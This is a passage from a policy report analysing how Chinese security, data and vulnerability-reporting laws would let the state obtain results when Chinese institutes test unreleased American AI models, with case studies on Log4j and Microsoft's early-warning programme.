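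The law also requires some reporting without a request from the authorities. Under Article 16, any citizen or organisation that discovers espionage must report it promptly to a state security organ. This duty doesn't cover most test results, such as a model's score in chemistry, because they don't reveal espionage. But if the institute found that an American model secretly collected information about Chinese officials who used it and sent it to a foreign agency, the institute would have to report the discovery, and the evidence would presumably include the test logs. The law punishes people who know of a spying crime and refuse to give evidence when asked, but an organisation that only failed to report would at most face the orders, warnings and staff discipline that Article 56 provides for lapses in security precautions.

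### Whether the purpose limit would exclude a foreign model

Officers who take data under Article 26 of the Counter-Espionage Law may not go beyond what their counter-espionage assignment requires. Article 11 allows the state security organs to use information obtained through this work only for counter-espionage, and requires them to keep trade secrets confidential. The National Intelligence Law restricts only disclosure, so the Counter-Espionage Law protects a developer better on this point. Read literally, Article 11 would forbid the MSS from passing the Shanghai logs, if seized in a spy case, to its own analysts of American technology.

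In the simplest case, the limit does exclude data about a foreign model. An officer who said they wanted the data to learn how well an unreleased American model can hack would be exceeding the law, because that purpose is not counter-espionage.

But an officer could easily find a better reason. Testing a foreign model means regular contact with a foreign company, and perhaps with a foreign government. Chinese researchers send prompts and reports, and foreigners ask them questions. Under Article 4 of the Counter-Espionage Law, a foreign institution that improperly obtained data touching China's national interests in this way could be committing espionage. To check, officers would want to see the whole exchange, including everything the foreign developer had sent. A general worry about contact with foreigners might be enough to start an "assignment", a term the law does not define.

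Article 70 loosens the limit further by applying the law's "relevant provisions" when the state security organs prevent, stop or punish acts other than espionage that endanger national security. It still requires such an act, so officials would have to claim that building or supplying a dangerous model is one, as they might under Article 11 of the Intelligence Law. It is also unclear how the rule that information may be used only for counter-espionage would work in a case that does not involve espionage.

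Even a strict reading of the Counter-Espionage Law would protect the developer only from demands made under that law. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires a national security purpose or a criminal investigation, and does not mention spying. An officer who could not justify taking the logs under the Counter-Espionage Law could ask for them under the Data Security Law, with the Intelligence Law as the basis.

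### Technical help under the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the new version took effect on 1 January 2026. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an English version, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Article 30 requires network operators to give technical support and assistance to the police and the state security organs when those agencies are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes.

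The law's definition of "network operator" extends beyond telecoms companies to anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. A network is any system of computers and related equipment that stores, transmits or processes information, so an institute with its own servers would seem to qualify. "Technical support" could also go beyond handing over a file. An officer might ask the institute's engineers to decrypt a disk, recover deleted answers or explain how the test software recorded its results.

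Article 70 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) lists refusing technical support to the police or state security organs as a violation, although CSET's translation omits that article.

Keeping no records might not be enough for a tester to protect a developer, because Article 23 requires network operators to monitor their networks and keep the relevant logs for at least six months. These logs record how the network operated and any security incidents, so they need not contain the prompts or the model's answers. But if they showed three weeks of heavy traffic to an American AI company, an officer could work out that a test had taken place and whom to question about it.

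Like the Counter-Espionage Law, the CSET text limits the use of information. Under Article 32, the internet regulator and other departments may use what they learn while protecting cybersecurity only for that purpose. This limit does not obviously cover Article 30, which serves national security and criminal investigations more generally.

The amendments mostly dealt with other matters. They added language on state support for AI. The Library of Congress (2026) reports that they also raised some fines and extended the law to any conduct abroad that harms China's cybersecurity. The earlier provision covered only foreign attacks on critical infrastructure.

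### What a tester may send abroad

The discussion so far has covered the flow of information from the tester to the Chinese state. A developer also expects something back from the tester, usually a report on the test results, which several Chinese laws could delay or block.

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval. Suppose a developer suspected the Shanghai institute of leaking the weaknesses of its model and sued for breach of contract in California. If the court ordered the institute to produce its logs, the institute would need that approval to comply. Article 36 should not prevent scientific exchange with a testing institute abroad, which is not a law enforcement body in any ordinary sense. It is less clear whether the article would cover a foreign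 regulator that both tests models and fines their developers.

Test results could also count as important data, which would make them subject to the rules on sending such data abroad. Those rules cover data "collected or produced" in China, so they could apply to an American model's answers. The American company might then have to wait for official clearance before receiving an analysis of its own product.

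An organisation can be fined much more for breaking these rules than for refusing the MSS. The Data Security Law sets a maximum fine of 500,000 yuan for refusing to give data to the police or the state security organs. The maximum is 5 million yuan for giving data to a foreign court without approval, and 10 million yuan for sending important data abroad in breach of the rules. In serious cases the authorities may also temporarily close the organisation or revoke its licence.

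The State Secrets Law is potentially stricter. Legislators revised it in February 2024, and the new text took effect that May. Ross (2024), in *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, notes that they passed it after two readings instead of the usual three and kept the original broad definition of a state secret. That definition, in Article 13 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (National People's Congress, 2024), includes scientific and technological secrets whose leakage may harm national security and interests. A sensitive finding becomes a state secret only if the authorities classify it through a legal procedure. Officials could plausibly classify a finding by the institute that a foreign model can break into software used across China's power grid.

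Article 13 also covers secrets that China has undertaken to keep for foreign countries. If China promised the United States to keep the details of an American model confidential, those details might become Chinese state secrets. This could help the developer, because every organisation and citizen in China would then have a legal duty to guard them, but it would not keep them from the Chinese state.

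The 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law added a lower category called "work secrets". According to Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets*, Article 64 covers information that is not a state secret but would have an adverse effect if disclosed, and does not define it clearly. Foreign companies worried that almost any document from a Chinese partner might qualify. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* says the category applies mainly to government agencies and related entities, and already appeared in the Civil Servant Law of 2005. In *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, Morrison Foerster also expects the changes to affect mainly state agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets, but advises multinationals that deal with them to take care.

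This may reassure a private company more than a state-linked tester, which could well count as one of the "related entities". An unpublished assessment that the institute wrote for a ministry might be a work secret even if a foreign developer already knew everything in it.

For individual researchers, the most frightening rule is probably the definition of espionage, which can include illegally providing a foreign institution with data related to national interests. A researcher can hardly know in advance what data officials will put in that category, so a cautious one would ask for approval before sending anything. Article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law also lets the MSS temporarily stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the person might, once abroad, harm national security or cause significant losses to national interests. The article does not require any suspicion of wrongdoing,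 so a researcher who had obeyed every rule could still be prevented from travelling to San Francisco to discuss test results.

Article 28 of the Cybersecurity Law adds a narrower restriction. It requires anyone who tests cybersecurity, or publishes information on software flaws and attacks, to follow national regulations, including China's rules on reporting software vulnerabilities. A serious violation can bring a fine of up to 1 million yuan.

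### The draft export controls of October 2026

China also controls technology exports through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted items. The July 2025 edition added several battery technologies (CSET, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2025). On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed 40 more entries, many of them on AI. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the draft would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and require licences for the other 26. The ministries allowed a month for comments but required exporters to start registering exports of all 40 immediately and to continue until the revised catalogue takes effect.

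The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large AI model, including weights, source code and architecture designs, if the model passed any one of three thresholds. These are 10²⁶ calculations in training, two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or a place in the global top ten on one of several measures. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above the training threshold, and only four released since mid-2024 above the size threshold. But the top-ten test is loose enough to cover many more. Technology that is already public, such as published weights, is exempt.

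These entries would have little effect on a Chinese report about an American model, because it would not normally contain Chinese model technology. They would matter if Washington asked for reciprocal access. Sending the weights of an unreleased Chinese model to a foreign institute might need a licence, though it is uncertain whether a loan for testing counts as an export. The draft covers selling or licensing technology abroad and passing control of it to a foreign owner, and it lets the Commerce Ministry add other cases. Black-box access should cause fewer difficulties because it does not transfer the technology. The draft also has entries on cyber capabilities, which could conceivably affect the attack tools a Chinese tester builds for its own evaluations.

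Any of these approvals could come too late. If the developer gave the institute its model three weeks before launch, a month-long review would make the findings useless for that release. A developer could avoid part of the problem by running the test on its own computers, where it would keep a record of every prompt and answer. It would still need the institute to explain what the answers meant, and the institute might need permission to do that.

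## The duty to report software vulnerabilities and what it shows

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report security flaws in their products to the government within two days, even if the government hasn't asked. This is the closest existing example of Chinese law moving technical findings from private parties to the state, and researchers have traced much of the route the reports take.

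### Who must report, and to whom

A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker can exploit. Anyone who knows about the flaw may be able to exploit it until the software's maker issues a patch (an update that repairs it), so intelligence services value unpatched flaws.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the rules jointly on 12 July 2021. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) sets out each group's duties. The heaviest fall on makers of hardware and software. For example, a Chinese company that learns of a flaw in its video-conferencing program, whether from its own engineers or from an outsider, must verify the flaw immediately, assess the possible damage, arrange a repair and report the flaw within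 two days on a platform that MIIT runs. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, the company must tell the supplier too. A maker that ignores an order to comply, or whose breach has serious consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, the same range as for refusing to hand over data under the Data Security Law.

Network operators must repair flaws in their own systems, but lawyers disagree about whether they must also report them. Duan and Xie list no such duty. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), in a chapter by the Chinese law firm Fangda Partners, says operators must also report flaws to MIIT within two days.

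The rules encourage but do not require people who find flaws in someone else's product to report them to the maker or to any of four state platforms. One of these is the database of the China Information Security Assessment Center, which the MSS runs. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, and they may not give undisclosed details to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker. For example, a researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in a German company's software can tell the company, but not the German government's cybersecurity agency.

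In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) argue that these rules together let the state learn of almost every flaw discovered in China. A researcher who wants a flaw fixed has to tell the maker, and the maker must then tell MIIT within two days. The argument is weaker for foreign makers, since the duty covers only companies that do business in China. Even so, Cary and Del Rosso found a handful of foreign firms on a list of companies that submit flaws in their own industrial control products.

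### From the ministry to the MSS

Cary and Del Rosso reconstructed the route these reports take from Chinese public documents, including the charters, handbooks and membership lists of the databases involved. The 2021 rules require MIIT to share reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national centre for responding to computer emergencies. CNCERT/CC has its own database, whose charter provides for sharing vulnerability data with partner organisations, which are supposed to build it into security products. The partners include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau, a contractor for the Chinese military, and a university centre that researches both attack and defence. An MSS office can therefore get a company's report without contacting the company.

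These documents show that the channel exists, but not what has passed through it. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can use MIIT's platform, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., so Cary and Del Rosso could not see which users can read which reports. They also did not trace any flaw from a company's report to an attack. They infer that the recipients use the reports for hacking, because organisations whose mission is hacking would be negligent not to.

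Some indirect evidence supports this. Microsoft's annual security report for 2022 found that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, and called this a "likely" result of the rules. Cary and Del Rosso concede that less than a year of data is too little to show a trend. A 2017 analysis by the security company Recorded Future found that the MSS-run database was slow to publish serious flaws, probably because MSS hackers were using them. But that database relied on voluntary reports, and the analysis came out four years before the rules. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states without qualification that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government, but the public evidence does not prove this.

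The MSS also gets flaws more directly, from security companies that join its database as "technical support units". There were 151 of these companies by 2023, up from fifteen in 2016. A company in the top tier must employ at least twenty vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the minimums for all the members total 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. Nobody outside the system knows how many the companies actually submit. Membership is voluntary, so the MSS was collecting flaws in bulk without a law requiring companies to report them.

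The police may have had a similar arrangement. Insurance Journal (2025) describes leaked chats in which employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, discussed asking the police ministry for flaws that contestants had found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking competition. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the chats for the Atlantic Council, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry.

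The reporting rules could also help defenders. If Chinese security firms can read the reports, they can start detecting attacks before a patch is ready, which Cary and Del Rosso accept would be a real advantage over the American system. But they doubt that defence explains the rules, because firms would have so little time to use the reports before a patch came out. Makers took nine days on average to patch a flaw after learning of it, according to figures for 2018 and 2019 from the security company Mandiant. At that pace, a flaw that a company reported on the second day would stay unpatched for about another week.

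### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

A few months after the rules took effect, MIIT disciplined Alibaba Cloud, China's largest cloud company, for reporting a flaw too late. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at the company, told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging program widely used in devices and servers. MIIT heard about the flaw from a third party on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. The flaw became public the same day.

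Later that month MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information on security threats. The South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug*, which took the news from a Chinese business newspaper, noted that the ministry had made no public statement. Alibaba owns the Post, but the company's response supports the account. Alibaba Cloud said its engineer had followed "industry norms", but it had not at first realised how severe the flaw was and had not shared the information in time.

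It is doubtful that Alibaba Cloud broke the rules. Apache makes Log4j, and the South China Morning Post pointed out that the rules only encourage companies to report flaws in other people's software. If Alibaba Cloud's own products contained Log4j, the two-day deadline arguably applied. But the reason ZDNet quotes is partly that the company had not effectively supported the ministry's work on threats and vulnerabilities, which sounds like a complaint about a bad partner. The penalty fits this reading, since MIIT withdrew a form of official recognition and, as far as the reports show, did not impose a fine.

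Global Times' *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch* cited experts who called the suspension a warning to other technology companies. State-linked testers would have reason to heed that warning, because a research institute that depends on a ministry for money and projects has more to lose from displeasing officials than Alibaba did. Such an institute might well treat reporting as compulsory even when it is only "encouraged".

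### Microsoft's early warnings

Foreign companies have had to decide what to share with Chinese partners that may have to report it. Microsoft faced this decision in its Active Protections Program, which gives security firms details of flaws in Microsoft products shortly before the monthly patches come out so that the firms can protect their customers sooner. In some cases Microsoft has included proof-of-concept code, which shows how to exploit the flaw and would be just as useful to an attacker.

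The programme had already leaked in 2012, nine years before the 2021 rules. *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that Microsoft had investigated a disclosure of confidential data, determined that a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had breached its non-disclosure agreement, and expelled the firm. According to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2025), Microsoft also suspected in 2021 that at least two other Chinese members had leaked flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign that Microsoft blamed on Hafnium, a Chinese espionage group.

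The third episode involved flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. A Vietnamese researcher, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, demonstrated them at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025 and won $100,000, according to Cyber Security News. Microsoft notified programme members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. teiss' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft observed the first attempts to exploit the flaws on the day of the last notice. Attackers then breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, and Beijing denied involvement.

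Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a security company in the programme, thought the "likeliest scenario" was that another member had used the information to build the attack, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The dates fit his theory but do not show who was responsible. Someone could have learned of the flaws through the contest or discovered them independently. Microsoft investigated and said only that there were "multiple working theories". Even if a Chinese member leaked the details, none of these accounts shows that they passed through MIIT's platform, so the case is not evidence that the reporting rules caused the attacks.

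Some of the suspicion comes from the members' other roles. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) lists the security company Qi An Xin as a member of Microsoft's programme. According to Cary and Del Rosso, Qi An Xin also runs a vulnerability database that feeds CNCERT/CC's database, and is one of the partners that receive data back. Qi An Xin could therefore easily pass on a warning from Microsoft, whether or not it has done so.

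In July 2025, without waiting for proof, Microsoft reduced the information it gives to programme members in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. A spokesperson said that year that these members would receive written descriptions at the same time as the patches. The programme's current terms are less strict. These members receive general information six hours before the patches, but no proof-of-concept code. Other members receive guidance 24 hours or five days ahead, depending on their record. Applicants must disclose any duty to report vulnerabilities to third parties. Chinese firms, including Alibaba and Baidu, were still on Microsoft's list of members in June 2026.

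Six hours is much less than the two days the rules allow, so a member that took the full two days would report a flaw that was already public. A member could still report at once, but without the code the MSS would have only a few hours to work out an attack from a general description. The programme is also less useful to members, who have less time and information to protect their customers.

On the narrow reading of the rules, the Chinese members have no duty to report Microsoft's flaws, because they did not make the products. Microsoft evidently did not want to rely on that reading. Dakota Cary, who welcomed the change, told Bloomberg that the members have to respond to incentives from their government. They would have to do so on any reading of the rules.

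Microsoft had already ended a deeper form of access. From at least 2003, it let Chinese officials inspect its source code for hidden backdoors, and these inspections later took place at special centres in China. In 2025 it confirmed that it had closed the centres and said nobody had visited one since 2019.

### Flaws in a model, and flaws that a model finds

A Chinese AI developer that finds a security flaw in its own model probably has to report it, because the rules cover software in general and officials have begun to record flaws in AI products. According to a notice on the investment platform Webull, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under MIIT, launched a vulnerability database for AI products on 12 December 2025. In April 2026 the MSS-run database issued a bulletin on a surge of AI-related flaws, according to Trivium China's *China's vulnerability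 database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026).

The Cybersecurity Law's new AI article covers matters such as ethics and risk monitoring, according to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025). The vulnerability rules seem not to have changed, since Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists them as in force and records no event after 2021. Neither report mentions a new duty for people who test other companies' models.

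A state-linked tester that finds a flaw in an American model is therefore in much the same position as Alibaba Cloud was with Log4j. The tester did not make the product, so the rules encourage it to report the flaw but do not require it to. If Fangda is right that network operators must report too, a tester that ran a copy of the model on its own servers might have to report the flaw as one in its own system. That argument would be much harder to make if the tester used the model over the internet, on the developer's machines.

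It is also unclear what counts as a vulnerability in a model. A bug that lets one user read another's conversations clearly counts. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to culture a pathogen is harder to classify, because it defeats the developer's safeguards without breaking into anything. A test score is not a vulnerability under any interpretation, so the rules would not require anyone to report that a new model had scored unusually well in chemistry.

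The rules have stranger effects when the model finds the flaws. Suppose the Shanghai institute asks an unreleased American model to search two hundred programs, and it finds one flaw in a Chinese database program and another in an American email server. Because the institute made neither program, it doesn't have to report either flaw. But if it warns the Chinese maker, that company must report the flaw to MIIT within two days. The institute is also allowed to warn the email server's American maker.

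But the institute apparently may not tell the AI developer about the two flaws, because the developer is a foreign organisation and made neither program. Read literally, the rules would forbid the institute to describe the flaws in its test report until they were public. If the model ran on the developer's computers, the developer would already have the model's answers, and it is unclear whether repeating them would break the rule. If the institute had its own copy of the model, the Chinese side could know about flaws that the developer did not. The same restriction would apply to a joint test with a foreign government institute. It would cover even flaws in the American model, which the Chinese testers could share with the developer but not with their foreign colleagues.

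The meaning of Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law is disputed, and the vulnerability rules also lend modest support to the view that it requires companies to help only when asked. The rules contain practical details that Article 7 lacks. If Article 7 already obliged companies to volunteer whatever might help the intelligence services, the three agencies would have had less need to write a separate rule for software flaws. However, governments often write detailed rules to implement a general duty that already exists.

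Chinese authorities could quickly write a similar rule for AI test results. Ministries and a regulator issued the vulnerability rules without a vote in the legislature, and the rules took effect seven weeks after publication. If a developer agreed to a long series of tests under the present rules, a duty to report the results could take effect before the tests ended.

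## How the laws would apply to a Chinese testing body

China has no single agency for testing advanced AI models. A foreign developer might deal with a university laboratory, a ministry's research institute or a centre tied to the MSS. The security laws apply to these bodies in almost the same way, but their links to the state differ, and those links largely determine who else would see the results.

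### The likely testers

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, would be the obvious partner, but it does not test models itself. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it mainly as a body that represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but their exact relationship with it is unclear, and CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A developer that signed an agreement with CnAISDA would still have to find out which of its members would run the test and keep the records.

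Its members include a policy institute at Tsinghua, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the US-China talks. Two more members belong to MIIT, the ministry that collects reports of software vulnerabilities. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), and the other is the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

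CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have done the most relevant testing. Before CnAISDA existed, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), identified both as promising partners for evaluation work. CAICT runs a platform called Fangsheng, which checks models' answers for problems such as gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". The Shanghai laboratory's SALAD-Bench is closer to the British and American institutes' work because it tests whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear.

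BAAI would be a more awkward choice because the United States added it to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025. It also develops advanced AI itself, and the Shanghai laboratory's main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry. Both would therefore have their own uses for what they learned about an American model, even if intelligence agencies never asked for it. CCID would raise a different concern because it also serves the military industry, where it says it offers testing and helps turn military-civilian innovations into products.

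Other candidates are outside CnAISDA. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the scientist Zeng Yi, appears to evaluate Chinese models. CNCERT/CC, the computer emergency centre, helped write China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document that covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also works with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which requires developers of large models to undergo security assessments. Another candidate is CNITSEC, the China Information Security Assessment Center, whose vulnerability database the MSS runs. If CNITSEC tested an American model, the MSS would presumably have the results from the start, whether or not CNITSEC had a legal duty to share them.

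### Knowledge without authority

The Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Regulators often cannot evaluate an advanced model, and the people who know most about testing models often have no power to regulate them. In China, CAICT and the research laboratories can assess a model but may have no say in what counts as a national security priority. The internet regulator, the police, the MSS and the military all have some authority over AI, but none specialises in judging the risks of the most advanced models.

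This gap probably makes the testers more interesting to the security services. Suppose the MSS wanted to know whether a new American model could break into a Chinese power grid. If its own staff could not judge that, the best people to ask would be the researchers who had just run the test. Those researchers would also find it hard to refuse, since they have little authority of their own.

According to the Asia Society, Chinese technical institutes do not appear to have built the links with cybersecurity and biosecurity bodies, or with the police, that would let them test models under classified conditions. Regular channels between the testers and the intelligence services may not exist yet either, so an intelligence officer might not know that a test had taken place or which of several thousand log files mattered. The Asia Society hopes that the talks with Washington will push Beijing to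 concentrate testing in a few members of CnAISDA and give them more power. American officials would then have a more capable counterpart, but one that would probably work more closely with the security agencies.

### Whether a foreign model is a security matter

The laws let officers demand help for national security and intelligence work. An article by Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, makes it hard for a tester to argue that a foreign company's unreleased product has nothing to do with either. Chen published it on 13 September 2026 in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, according to *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, a report in the Singapore newspaper Zaobao.

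Chen listed six risks from AI. One was a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, and he named two American models as signs of it, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws in bulk and link them into attacks automatically, putting China's critical information infrastructure at serious risk. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

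Chen's article cannot change a statute, but it shows how the minister who heads the service most likely to ask for test results could justify the request. Finding out whether a new model threatens Chinese infrastructure would seem to qualify as a national security purpose under Article 35 of the Data Security Law. Article 2 of the National Intelligence Law should be even easier to satisfy, because Chen tells his readers to apply the overall security doctrine, which Article 2 invokes, to AI (translated in Cowhig (2026), *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). The doctrine already covered new technologies before Chen wrote. The State Council Information Office's white paper *新时代的中国国家安全* (May 2025) has a section on keeping emerging fields safe and reliable.

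Chen's article would be less useful to an officer relying on Article 11 of the National Intelligence Law, which concerns harmful foreign conduct, because Chen did not go as far as saying that building or supplying such a model is itself harmful.

To use the Counter-Espionage Law, officers would need to suspect spying or something close to it. Another of Chen's six risks might supply that suspicion. He warned that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect Chinese secrets, and that some Chinese users send sensitive information abroad by putting it into foreign AI products. A tester does something similar when it sends thousands of prompts to an American company, particularly if a realistic hacking test describes how Chinese networks are built. That could give officers grounds to examine the whole exchange.

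Outside observers differ a little on how hostile the article is. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks it shows that China regards foreign AI models as an active threat, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that Chen also stressed safety, though mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty and rivalry with other countries. MIIT, like the MSS, has taken an interest. It said in July that it had found security risks in some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Dima's *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea Partidului Comunist* (2026).

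Western governments see these models in much the same way. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June that advanced models could reshape hacking within months. An American executive order issued that month encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, for classified evaluations led by national security agencies. The MSS is probably at least as interested in these models as its American counterparts are. Chen's article is therefore weak evidence of a plan to exploit foreign testing, but much better evidence that a Chinese tester could not turn an officer away by saying that the model was irrelevant to state security.

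Chen also wanted closer monitoring of AI risks, more research into where the technology is heading and regular safety guidance for companies and government departments. He called for cooperation across departments as well, according to *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. The testing institutes are the natural source of the technical findings this work would need, though none of the proposals creates a legal duty to report.

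### Three testers and one model

Suppose an American developer gives outside testers access to a new model three weeks before launch. In one test, the model breaks into fourteen of twenty practice networks. A tester finds a short prompt that reliably gets past the model's refusals. The model also discovers a previously unknown flaw in an American email server. Under the arrangement that gives testers the most access, the developer also hands over the model's weights.

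The tester could be an institute inside a Chinese ministry with its records in Beijing, a laboratory at a Chinese university, or one Chinese citizen whose laboratory in Shanghai has lent her to an international testing team in Singapore for a year.

The table shows how the laws would probably apply to each tester. An asterisk marks an inference from the wording of the laws or from the tester's position, where no published rule or case settles the point. "Fine" is the Data Security Law's penalty for refusing a data request, and "detention" is the National Intelligence Law's penalty for obstruction. The table omits the duty to report any espionage they discovered, which would apply to all three testers.

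| Tester | Information | Duty to volunteer | Duty on request | Known penalty | Realistic way to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry institute | Test scores | None in the security laws | Yes | Fine, detention | Ask the ministry to object* |
| Ministry institute | Prompts that defeat safeguards | Probably none* | Yes | Fine, detention | Ask the ministry to object* |
| Ministry institute | Software flaws | None for other makers' products, though the rules encourage reporting | Yes | Fine, detention | Hardly any, since its ministry collects flaws* |
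| Ministry institute | Weights | None* | Yes, if it has a copy | Fine, detention | None once it has a copy* |
| University laboratory | Test scores | None in the security laws | Yes | Fine, detention | Delay until the scores are public* |
| University laboratory | Prompts that defeat safeguards | Probably none* | Yes | Fine, detention | Delay until the developer has fixed the weakness* |
| University laboratory | Software flaws | None for other makers' products, though the rules encourage reporting | Yes | Fine, detention | Delay until the maker has issued a patch* |
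| University laboratory | Weights | None* | Yes, if it has a copy | Fine, detention | None once it has a copy* |
| Citizen in Singapore | Test scores | None* | Yes, for what she knows* | Detention, once she is in China* | Decline while abroad* |
| Citizen in Singapore | Prompts that defeat safeguards | None* | Yes, for what she knows* | Detention, once she is in China* | Decline while abroad, or say she has forgotten the wording* |
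| Citizen in Singapore | Software flaws | Probably none, since the rules are about products and work in China* | Yes, for what she knows* | Detention, once she is in China* | Decline while abroad, or say she has forgotten the details* |
| Citizen in Singapore | Weights | None* | Disputed, because she would first have to copy them* | Unclear* | Say truthfully that she has no copy* |

The ministry institute and the university laboratory have the same legal duties, because the Data Security Law and the National Intelligence Law bind organisations of every kind. They differ in who might resist an officer's demands on their behalf.

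The institute's director would probably report the fourteen break-ins to the ministry as part of the job, long before anyone from the MSS asked. If an officer then wanted the full logs, the director's best hope of resisting would be the ministry's support. The Asia Society describes Chinese agencies that pursue overlapping agendas and check one another's authority. A ministry that valued its institute's contacts with foreign developers might insist that the MSS raise the matter at a higher level, which could delay or narrow the request. But this objection would protect the ministry's own authority more than the developer's secrets, because the ministry would already have the scores and Article 5 of the National Intelligence Law requires it to work closely with the intelligence institutions.

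A university laboratory has more reason to publish. Once the scores are in a paper and the developer has fixed the weakness that the prompt exposed, an officer would gain little by demanding the scores or the prompt. If the officer came during the test, however, everything would still be secret. The professors could ask for the officer's identification and check that the request had been approved, but this would delay compliance by days at most.

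A researcher's rank might also matter. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping and could perhaps complain to someone senior to the officer. The doctoral student who ran the tests would not have that option, and the National Intelligence Law would let officers question the student directly.

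The researcher in Singapore still has the duty in Article 7, but officers could get from her only what she remembers. A result such as "fourteen out of twenty" is easy to remember, and so is a short prompt. She might recall which part of the email server had the flaw, though perhaps not in enough detail to build an attack, and she could not memorise the weights of a large model.

To obtain the weights through her, the MSS would have to ask her to copy them secretly. The argument Huawei's lawyers made about backdoors is strongest here, because she would be stealing from a foreign employer, which is probably a crime in Singapore. The National Intelligence Law makes no exception for such cases, but a researcher who refused would have a much better argument than an institute that refused to hand over its files.

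Her greatest difficulty may be routine reporting. If her laboratory in Shanghai still pays her, it may expect a written account of what she did on her secondment. Once she sends it, the information is data stored in China, and officers can ask the laboratory for it under Article 35. The confidentiality agreement she signed in Singapore would be a good reason for her to leave things out, but the laboratory could not use it to refuse the MSS, because none of the Chinese laws exempts information that a private contract protects.

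### Channels that need no intelligence law

Test results would reach the state most simply through a ministry institute's routine reports. CAICT and CCID both belong to MIIT, and officials there would expect to hear what a new American model can do, if only because it affects industrial policy. MIIT already shares companies' vulnerability reports with the police ministry and CNCERT/CC, so it has links to the security system. It could pass on a report about an AI model through the same links, and the institute might never find out.

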